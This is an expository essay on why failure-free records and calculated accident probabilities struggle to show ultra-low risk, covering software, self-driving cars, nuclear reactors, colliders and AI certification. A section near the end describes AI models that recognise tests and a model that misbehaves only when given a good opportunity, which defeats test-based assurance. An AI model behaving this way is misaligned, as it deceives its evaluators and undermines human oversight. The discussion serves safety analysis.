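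After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99% chance of surviving a ten-hour flight. It has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and about a 0.1% chance of surviving a million. This observer would have to watch the system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

Real engineers know something about a system before they test it. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's general formula, this prior knowledge counts as *b* extra failure-free hours, so the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure becomes (*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*). If the engineers need an even chance of another million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000, *b* has to be 999,000. Before the test, they must already think the system has an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours, and a test without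 failures adds only 1,000 hours to that figure.

Such a strong belief is hard to justify. A developer can point to its past successes, but if its method has worked *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started with no information about the method's success rate should give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of working next time. After ten successes out of ten, that is about 92%. Even this assumes that the ten earlier products are known to have reached the required reliability. A mathematical proof that the software is correct would help more, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

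Western civil aviation authorities do not ask for a statistical demonstration that software meets the one-in-a-billion target, and instead require developers to follow approved practices. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this means setting a requirement, admitting that nobody can show it has been met, and accepting insufficient evidence instead. The practices may still work well. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified in this way. That count depends on what one calls a software failure, however. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, as its specification required. British nuclear regulators instead limited how reliable software could be claimed to be. Under their 1991 draft guidance,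 a safety analysis could never assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and thought its basic message still held. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate far more tests, but the results were then open to doubt about whether the simulator was accurate and whether each output was judged correctly. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could show, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

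### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars have a less extreme target. In 2013 American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. That distance is 3 divided by the human drivers' rate.

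Zhao and colleagues thought this ignored too much, since nobody would put a car on the road without some reason to think it safe. A standard Bayesian calculation could include those reasons, but it needs a prior probability for every possible death rate. Few engineers could defend such a detailed prior, and when there are no failures, the answer depends heavily on it.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, engineers state only beliefs that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief. The analyst finds the prior that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim after the test, and uses that level of confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the worst-case probability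 that software will keep running without failure.

With the 90% prior, the car needs only 69 million miles without a death. The engineers begin at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the car and need 19 to 1, so the record has to multiply the odds by only about 2.1. In the worst case, the other 10% of their belief goes to a car barely worse than the target, the kind of unsafe car that is hardest to tell from a safe one. That car has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while a car a hundred times safer than the target has a 99% chance, which is about 2.1 times as high.

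A sceptic who starts with 10% confidence in the car needs 476 million miles. After the 69 million that satisfied the engineers, the sceptic's confidence would be only 19%, even though both agree about everything that happened on the road. Further driving will eventually bring their confidence levels together.

Conservative Bayesian inference also becomes stricter than RAND's method once people have died. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet that had caused 43 deaths. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles under RAND's method, but 79 billion under conservative Bayesian inference, even with the 90% prior.

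### Operating a little in order to operate more

Bishop and colleagues looked for a more modest claim that a short record could support. They asked how much longer a vehicle could run with an acceptably small chance of any mishap, rather than whether its accident rate is low enough for all future use. Each safe period then justifies a longer one, a process they call *confidence bootstrapping*.

Suppose engineers build a self-driving vehicle for a simple, controlled place such as a mine. They are 92% confident that it has no fault that could ever cause a mishap, and they want 95% confidence that the next period of operation will pass without one. Bishop and colleagues found that the vehicles can then run for about five times as long as they have already run safely. Five vehicles that operate safely for two years accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which justifies 600 more, or ten years for the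 same five vehicles. If the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months, although safe operation during that time will justify further use.

The calculation again assumes the worst case for the remaining doubt, which is a fault with about a 70% chance of causing no mishap so far and an 83% chance of causing one in the longer period ahead. After the clean record, the probability that the vehicle has such a fault falls from 8% to 5.7%, and the probability of a mishap from it in the next period is 4.8%. Most of the confidence comes from the engineers' initial belief that there was a 92% chance the vehicle would never have a mishap of this kind. To reach 99% confidence over the same period, they would have to start at about 98%.

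Nobody can plausibly be 92% sure that the software in a car for public roads has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the approach for such cars only in the early stage, when the fleet is small and a very low accident rate is almost as good as zero. A single accident destroys the confidence built up by this approach. They think this is the right response to an early accident, but even an acceptably safe car model will have accidents once millions of people own one.

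Philip Koopman, an American specialist in self-driving car safety, objected to the whole idea in *SCSC Talk: Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argued that it exposes other road users to undue risk while the developer collects the evidence, and that calling the software "probably perfect" does not avoid this. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concluded that safety testing with no driver in the car is itself unsafe. The 5% that the engineers accept is a chance that somebody gets hurt, possibly a pedestrian who had no say in it.

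However, Strigini (2021) cited an estimate that cars that cut road deaths by 10%, if introduced soon, would save more lives over 30 years than cars that cut them by 90% but arrived later. He noted that the public might dislike the transfer of risk. The estimate applies only if the early cars are safer, and people would have to decide to release them before the record was long enough to show that.

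Koopman proposed building confidence step by step in the *safety case* instead of relying on miles driven. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This proposal is closer to bootstrapping than it sounds, because the engineers' 92% also has to come from an argument about the vehicle's design and checks. Koopman's objection is strongest where that argument is weak and developers expect the miles to make up for it.

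### Certifying an AI model by sampling

Levy and Perl propose applying aviation's approach to AI. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions it covers. A tester would then check whether the model stays below that limit, without needing to see how the model works internally.

For an image classifier, the tester takes a picture that the model labels correctly and makes many copies, each with small random changes. For each copy, the tester records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal curve, the tester can use the curve's tail to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, even if it has not yet done so. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

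Relying on the curve could save a great deal of testing, but it replaces observations of rare cases with an assumption about them. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores are sometimes not normal, even after a mathematical adjustment, and that the formal guarantee then fails. In one comparison on such data, the estimate was 94.44% and the exact figure was 94.61%. That error hardly matters for a score near 94%, but it is more than a million times the one-in-a-billion limit in their example of an emergency-braking system.

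The margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, is a further difficulty. The inequality bounds how far an average of random samples is likely to fall from the true average. Reducing the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence takes about 2.3 billion billion samples. Counting failures instead would take 4.6 billion samples, provided there were none.

The certificate would cover only random variation within the declared conditions, not deliberate attacks or unfamiliar situations. The proposal could still be useful for less demanding limits, because it would make an authority say publicly how much risk it accepts.

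### When the system or its surroundings change

The road calculations assume that test driving resembles later driving and that the car stays the same. In a December 2025 message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, sent to a system-safety mailing list, a member of Zhao's team agreed with Koopman that such assumptions are normally wrong. The calculations still help expose inflated claims, because a record too short to support a claim under ideal conditions will not support it under worse ones.

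Miles driven in summer are weak evidence of safety on ice, and one test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will later operate. *CUBICS*, a 2026 method for assessing the machine-learning parts of such vehicles, therefore estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. It also treats proof by mileage as impractical for rare catastrophes. Language models can be sensitive to much smaller differences in their situation. Levy and Perl cite a finding that minor changes in the form of a harmful request switched leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

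What an accident-free record can show also depends on how people keep it. A monitor that decides when a car should brake can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad showed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) that if the log omits which kind of failure occurred, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data cautiously.

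When a system or its surroundings change, part of the old record may still count as evidence. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and was about to move to another. If its developers are 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for it, they need about 19 million more miles there. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million they would need if they started afresh with the same 90% confidence in the car's design. This happens because the calculation applies the 90% only to the first city. For the second, it uses only the weaker belief that the car will be no less safe there. The same arithmetic applies to a new version of the software.

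Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season. They wanted to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios were worth about 120 failure-free summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already complete, the winter record raised worst-case confidence from 84% to 90%, and the gain levelled off as the winter record grew. They kept the car fixed and left software updates to future work, which is a serious gap for AI models because developers replace them every few months.

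### When more clean tests lower confidence

The calculations also assume that tests are independent, so that a system with a given failure rate has the same chance of failing each test, whatever happened in earlier ones. Salako and Zhao examined what happens if an assessor has some doubt about this and allows that one success may make another more likely. In the extreme case, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing the first test has a 99.99% chance of passing a million.

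A simplified example shows the effect. An assessor wants to show that some shutdown software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and begins with three possibilities:

- 75%: the software fails once in 100,000 demands, and the tests are independent.
- 20%: it fails once in 10,000, and the tests are independent.
- 5%: it fails once in 10,000, but the test outcomes cluster completely.

The table compares this assessor with one who is certain that the tests are independent and gives the whole 25% to the second possibility.

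| Clean tests so far | Confidence, if certain of independence | Confidence, with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | below 0.1% |

At first, clean tests are evidence against ordinary bad software, and confidence rises. But even good software that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million tests. A million tests without a failure are much easier to explain if the tests cannot reveal failures, perhaps because they are too easy or because the people checking the results are missing errors.

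Salako and Zhao proved that, in the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, any doubt of this kind eventually drives confidence towards zero. A reasonable assessor can avoid this decline by ruling out the clustering, for example by showing that the tests do catch faults. An assessor who thinks the software may have no faults at all also avoids it, because perfect software would also pass a million tests. Their follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), showed that confidence in this second case levels off below certainty. With a 70% prior that the software is faultless and a 5% doubt about independence, it levels off at about 93%.

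They also found that a record with a few failures can sometimes support more confidence than one with none, because the failures show that the tests can be failed, which makes the successes stronger evidence.

### A system that can recognise a test

For most machines, test results may not be independent because the testing was careless. An AI model that can recognise a test gives a stronger reason to doubt independence, and some current models produce statements during tests that they think they are being tested. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, so the outcomes will be correlated. The tests also no longer resemble real use in the respect that matters most, even if the tester has copied every other detail. Running a million tests on the same unchanged model would not solve either problem.

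The assumption of a constant failure rate can also be wrong. Bishop and colleagues let a vehicle run for five times as long as before because they assume that a fault has the same chance of appearing on each trip. A model that would misbehave only when it had a good opportunity would not have a constant chance of failure, and its past operation would put no limit on how it behaved once people gave it new powers.

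Bootstrapping also depends on people surviving its failures. When a vehicle in a mine has an accident, its operators can stop the fleet and look for the fault, so the 5% risk may have been worth taking. Nobody would accept a 5% risk of a catastrophe that ends any chance of correction. Suppose people would accept a risk of one in a million. In the calculation for the mine, a clean record reduces the worst-case risk over the next period by only about 40%, so their initial doubt could be no more than about 1.7 in a million. If the next period were only as long as the record so far, their initial doubt could be 4 in a million. Either way, they would need nearly all the assurance before the first day of use.

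Bishop and colleagues allow a broader definition of a mishap that includes a vehicle breaking its safety limits without hurting anyone. AI developers could likewise count lesser failures that they can survive and correct, but a record without such failures would be only indirect evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

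## Calculated accident probabilities and how they have fared

When no record could be long enough to show that a system is safe, engineers can calculate the chance of an accident instead. Even if they have never seen a reactor core melt, they can estimate how likely it is by combining the rates of more common failures, such as pumps not starting, in the kind of tree whose results Weinberg found suspect. Nuclear engineers have done this for half a century. Several cores have melted in that time, so people can compare the calculations with what happened.

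### From failed pumps to a melted core

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to its possible causes. Suppose an imaginary reactor needs electricity to keep its core cool:

- It loses outside power once in ten years.
- Two diesel generators should then start, and either one is enough. Each fails 1 time in 100.
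- If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam should take over. It also fails 1 time in 100.

In the fault tree, a generator can fail because of a flat battery (0.6%) or a blocked fuel line (0.4%). Either cause is enough, so the engineer adds them and gets 1%. The plant loses its backup power only if both generators fail, so here the engineer multiplies: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The event tree then gives the frequency of core damage:

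0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 per year

That is once in ten million years, and the engineer calculated it using only failures that happen often enough to be counted. A full analysis adds up the frequencies of thousands of such paths. The total is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents that damage a reactor's core, per reactor per year. The analysis for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 starting events, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*).

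The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose 1 in 20 generator failures comes from something that stops both generators, such as a delivery of bad fuel. The chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0006, and core damage becomes about six times as frequent. Suppose also that once in 10,000 years a flood cuts the power lines and disables both generators and the pump. The flood alone makes core damage 1,000 times as frequent as first calculated. If the owners installed a third generator in the same basement, the original calculation would give one in a billion instead of one in ten million, but the real risk would hardly change.

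In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014), the physicist Suvrat Raju uses the example of the Fukushima plant, which had 13 backup generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 at once.

Calculations of core damage frequency also treat the events that start accidents as independent of the state of the reactor's protections, as *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out. At Chernobyl, the operators had switched off some protections to run a test, and the test set off the accident.

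An engineer can also leave a path out of the tree. In the imaginary plant, a relief valve might stick open and let the cooling water escape, and the operators might misread their instruments and turn down the emergency cooling. If that happened once in 50,000 years, it would be 200 times as frequent as the accident in the tree. Better data on generators would never reveal the missing path, because somebody has to think of it first.

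### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability therefore holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The reader should therefore put the total risk at about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same doubt would barely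 change an estimate of 10%.

An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw in a risk calculation may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know lives depend on it.

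Experts also make mistakes about physics they understand well. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. It produced 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord and colleagues class this as an error in the model rather than in the underlying theory or the arithmetic. A fault tree that omits a path to an accident has the same kind of error.

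### The collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or by turning ordinary matter into a hypothetical substance called strange matter. A 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the strange-matter risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the analysis had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to bound.

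The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean that the machine was dangerous.

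Ord and colleagues wrote shortly before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was due to start. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had given a reason to believe that it was. Ord and colleagues concluded that the collider's safety report should not be the final word on the risk, though they did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

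*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), shows how often the argument for the collider's safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that CERN's new collider might. CERN argued in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate at once, but a year later a pioneer of the theory of evaporation cast doubt on this. CERN then commissioned a third argument, published in 2008, which drew on observations of dense stars. All five members of CERN's safety assessment group came from its own theory division. Johnson also notes that four engineering reviews missed a simple imbalance of forces that wrecked one of the collider's magnets in a 2007 test.

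Given this history, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error looks very optimistic. But the conclusion survived each time an argument failed, which is some reason to think that disaster is unlikely even when an argument is flawed. CERN's defenders also had an argument that did not depend on black holes evaporating: natural particles strike stars and planets at higher energies than any collider can reach. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but that is very little evidence against a risk as small as one in ten million.

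### Guessing the missing term

Nobody can measure P(X | not A), so a critic can make the total alarming by guessing a high value. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, so they work backwards from the risk people would accept to what the term would have to be. The project's defenders must then explain why they believe it is that low. Leaving the term out has the same effect as guessing zero.

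An error in a report's risk estimate could also mean that the true risk is lower, but when the estimate is one in a billion, there is far more room above it than below. Ord and colleagues also applied their method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, and a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million, the overall risk is still about one in ten million.

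The remaining objection is that applying the formula might rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. The reply is that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the catastrophe, and the two risks cancel out. This reasoning works for pencils but is less helpful for a new experiment, where people disagree about whether a mechanism is plausible.

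Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, makes the same point about aircraft. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner designs have an accident on no more than one flight in ten million, as their certificates say, but 10% are really much worse and have one on every hundredth flight. Someone who boards a new design, knowing nothing else about it, accepts a risk of about

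0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or 1 in 1,000. If the certificate said one in a billion, the answer would be the same, because almost all the risk comes from the designs whose certificates are wrong.

These figures are illustrative, and real airliners are much safer. Designs that have an accident once in 100 flights would also be easy to detect. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the chance that a design is one of the bad ones falls from 10% to about 1 in 200,000. But if the bad designs have an accident once in 100,000 flights, the passenger's risk starts at about one in a million, ten times the certified risk, and 1,000 safe flights hardly reduce it.

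People can find out how often certificates are wrong, at least where accidents happen. Nuclear power is the best place to look because its engineers published their calculations before the accidents.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1971 officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in America, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. They thought they could prove this with fault trees, which NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed. But Stephen Hanauer, one of the agency's advisers, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

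In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator that year, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years on average for 100 reactors. The study acknowledged that nobody could prove it had considered every kind of accident, but argued that its search had been systematic enough to make an important omission unlikely.

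Critics attacked the Reactor Safety Study so fiercely that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the Study's method and called the Study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. It gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the estimate, but it also treated failures with a common cause inadequately, which lowered it. They were certain only that the Study had greatly understated its own uncertainty.

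One example from Lewis and colleagues concerned a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. Four relief valves failed five and a half hours into the fire, and the Study estimated how likely they were to have failed sooner, when the reactor was in more danger. It assumed that they failed at random with an average life of five and a half hours, and got 63%. In fact the valves ran on compressed air and failed because they had used up their supply. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 on the next one.

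They disagreed about what the Study might have missed. Some thought that unidentified accidents could raise the risk by a small multiple at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that applying the method to something as complicated as a reactor could give anyone high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience alone could show.

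In the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors*, Robert MacNeil later asked Lewis whether the findings might be right with no way to measure whether they were. Lewis answered, "That's exactly right." The engineering firm Science Applications, Inc., however, judged in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the Study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. Careful reviewers could therefore agree that the Study understated its uncertainty and still disagree about whether its estimate was too high or too low.

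The NRC declared that it no longer considered the Study's estimates of overall risk reliable. A few months after Lewis and colleagues reported, the core melted at Three Mile Island. The accident followed much the same path as the stuck valve in the imaginary plant, but the Study had done well here, concluding that small leaks, minor disturbances and human errors contributed a good deal to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and enforcement did not reflect this. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, describes it as "rescued by a major reactor accident". The accident cast doubt on the estimate of how often cores would melt, but also gave engineers a reason to take the method seriously as a guide to what could go wrong.

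### Counting melted cores

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Calculating an accident rate from this requires deciding how many accidents there were, and *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that no authoritative public list of them exists.

Raju counts eight accidents, or one per 1,906 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima, two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. In *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's own body, counts three significant accidents in over 18,500 reactor-years, or about one per 6,200. In *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, Visualizing Energy calculates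 one per 1,900 reactor-years from ten melts, but warns that many occurred at experimental reactors and most in the industry's early years.

The choice greatly affects how accurate the *Reactor Safety Study* appears. Its rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies an average of 0.75 melts in 15,000 reactor-years. For each count, the table gives the probability of at least that many accidents if that rate had been right everywhere and accidents were independent.

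| What counts | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, and Fukushima as one accident | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% |
| The same, with Chernobyl | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| The same, with Fukushima as three accidents | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Raju's eight | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 800,000 |

Each choice is defensible. The American engineers never analysed Chernobyl's Soviet design, so the accident is not a fair test of their calculation, but it belongs in an estimate of how often reactors melt. Raju counts the Fukushima reactors separately because each contributed its own years of operation to the total, which is right for the average rate. But one tsunami melted all three, so they are not independent evidence, and the case against the Study is weaker than the last two rows suggest. The first accident at Saint-Laurent melted only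 50 kilograms of fuel. Wheatley and colleagues mention a common definition that requires 1% of the core to melt, which in a large reactor would be much more.

On all four counts, the observed rate is higher than the Study's estimate, by a factor of about 3 to 10. The Study's summary gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. At the top of that range, one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of five or more melts would have been 32%. Anyone who defends the Study this way has to accept that its range included a melt somewhere in the world about every ten years, once about 400 reactors were running.

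Later calculations fare no better in most comparisons. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three to five core-damage events, whereas a conservative figure of one in 10,000 would predict about one. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reported that almost all studies of the historical record had found that the calculations dramatically understated the risk.

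Raju challenged the makers of reactors proposed for India, who claimed core damage frequencies between one in ten million and seven in ten million. Starting with no opinion about the true rate, and counting Fukushima as one accident, Raju found a probability of about 4 in a trillion trillion that the rate was as low as one in ten million. However, the makers' figures were for new designs, and the cores that melted were in older ones. Raju also found that assuming safety had improved exponentially over the years did not make the makers' figures credible. That test is reasonable, but it still depends on an assumption about how much the new reactors resemble the old ones.

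The main dispute is whether reactors have become safer. Rose and Sweeting looked for signs that the industry had learned from its accidents and found little or no effect, depending on which list of accidents they used. There have been so few core melts that even a real improvement would be hard to detect. Wheatley and colleagues used less serious events, which are more numerous, and estimated that the frequency of core damage in American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They put it below one in 10,000 now, close to the calculated figures. But they used the industry's kind of model to judge how near each event came to core damage, so their estimate is not a fully independent check on the models. They also report that the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the significant events in America between 2000 and 2010.

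The World Nuclear Association's total implies about 3,250 reactor-years after 2012 with no accident added to its list. The chance of an accident-free run that long would be 42% at Rose and Sweeting's rate and 18% at Raju's, so the years since Fukushima do not settle the question.

### What makes airliners trustworthy

Commercial aviation has the same problem in principle, since regulators expect failure rates that no test could demonstrate, but few people doubt that airliners are safe. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that the calculations and tests behind a certificate could not justify so much confidence by themselves, and that it comes mainly from long service. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and keep what has worked, and airlines fly enough to expose hidden faults. Investigators study the crashes and engineers correct the causes, including ones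 nobody had thought of.

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 because metal fatigue had weakened their cabins. Later designers knew to guard against fatigue. According to Downer, the safety of a modern airliner depends on many such lessons, some of them learned from fatal accidents. The calculations became trustworthy because experience revealed failures that engineers had not imagined, not because engineers got better at imagining failures in advance.

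If he is right, aviation is a poor model for reactors. Only a few hundred reactors exist, they differ a good deal from one another, and, as Häfele argued, their accidents are too destructive for trial and error. Small changes can also be unsafe. The 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner that had been flying for half a century, but new software contributed to its two crashes.

The records of nuclear power and aviation offer little help with a catastrophe that can happen only once. We know that reactor calculations were too optimistic, and roughly by how much, only because cores melted and people survived to count the meltdowns. Aviation corrects its calculations after accidents that kill hundreds of people but leave others able to ground the fleet. If the first serious failure ends the chance to correct anything, a path to failure that the calculation omitted will go undetected until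 it causes the catastrophe. A technology that changes quickly also lacks a long service record against which to check calculations, even while its failures are still small.

Ord and colleagues' formula requires an estimate of P(not A), the probability that a careful safety argument is wrong. People can estimate this by counting failed arguments in many fields, without waiting for the catastrophe in their own. The count does not measure how likely the catastrophe is once the argument has failed.

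### Deciding without the outcome

Regulators have to set a standard without waiting for any of this. Raju reports that the NRC's goal is a calculated core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year, and a large release of radioactivity no more often than one in a million per year. Lewis and colleagues had recommended using such calculations mainly to find weak points and compare designs, and avoiding absolute probabilities unless enough data supported them.

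Western civil aviation authorities accept good practice in software development, but the British nuclear regulator asks for two lines of argument when safety depends on a computer system. The developer must show that it followed high standards from specification to final testing. Separately, people independent of the developer must examine and test the finished product. If each argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being unsound, and the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 100. But the same error can make both arguments unsound. If both rely on the specification, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that it is wrong, the chance that both are unsound is at least 1 in 20.

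Strigini thinks extra arguments are worth having even when the main one looks conclusive. Safety analyses often contain material that would support a weaker claim, such as one accident in 10,000 flights, if the main claim of one in ten million proved wrong. Regulators like to see this material, though it would be superfluous to anyone certain of the main claim. In the airliner example, suppose the weaker claim holds for 99 out of every 100 designs whose certificates are wrong. The risk of boarding a new design then falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50,000, even though the main argument is no stronger.

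These rules specify what kind of evidence to ask for, but not who has to provide it when experts disagree. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that this should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The worse a possible disaster, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Other institutions already work this way. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

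Price was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thought the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to dismiss such a large risk with the confidence required. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the species. Anyone who wants to dismiss the concern would have to show that the risk is roughly that low.

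Probabilities of this kind are often little more than expert opinion. Price replies that this is normal in risk management, and that decision-makers must work with what they have, since doing nothing is also a choice. People can use this principle to decide when to take a risk seriously, but not how much to give up to reduce it, and precautions can be costly or cause harm themselves.

Price also considers the worry that a large enough imagined disaster would justify stopping anything, however improbable. He answers that this doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. That answer would not have helped anyone deciding whether to switch on the collider, because the physicists' own figures were close to zero and the only substantial probability was that they had made a mistake.

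## Precursor events as substitutes for the accident

To calculate the chance of a meltdown, an engineer has to imagine the failures that would lead to one. Sometimes the first few happen at a real plant. Suppose a plant loses outside power while mechanics have one of its two backup generators apart, leaving only the other generator and a steam-driven pump to keep the core cool. Even if the generator starts and the core doesn't melt, the event is evidence about the risk of a meltdown, and events like it are much more common than meltdowns. American regulators have collected records of them since 1979 and have used them to estimate how often core damage should occur.

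### What counts as a precursor

A *precursor* is an observed event that would have led to the accident if certain further failures had also occurred. The *conditional accident probability* is the chance of the accident given that a precursor has occurred. Both definitions refer to a particular accident, which in the American programme is damage to a reactor's core.

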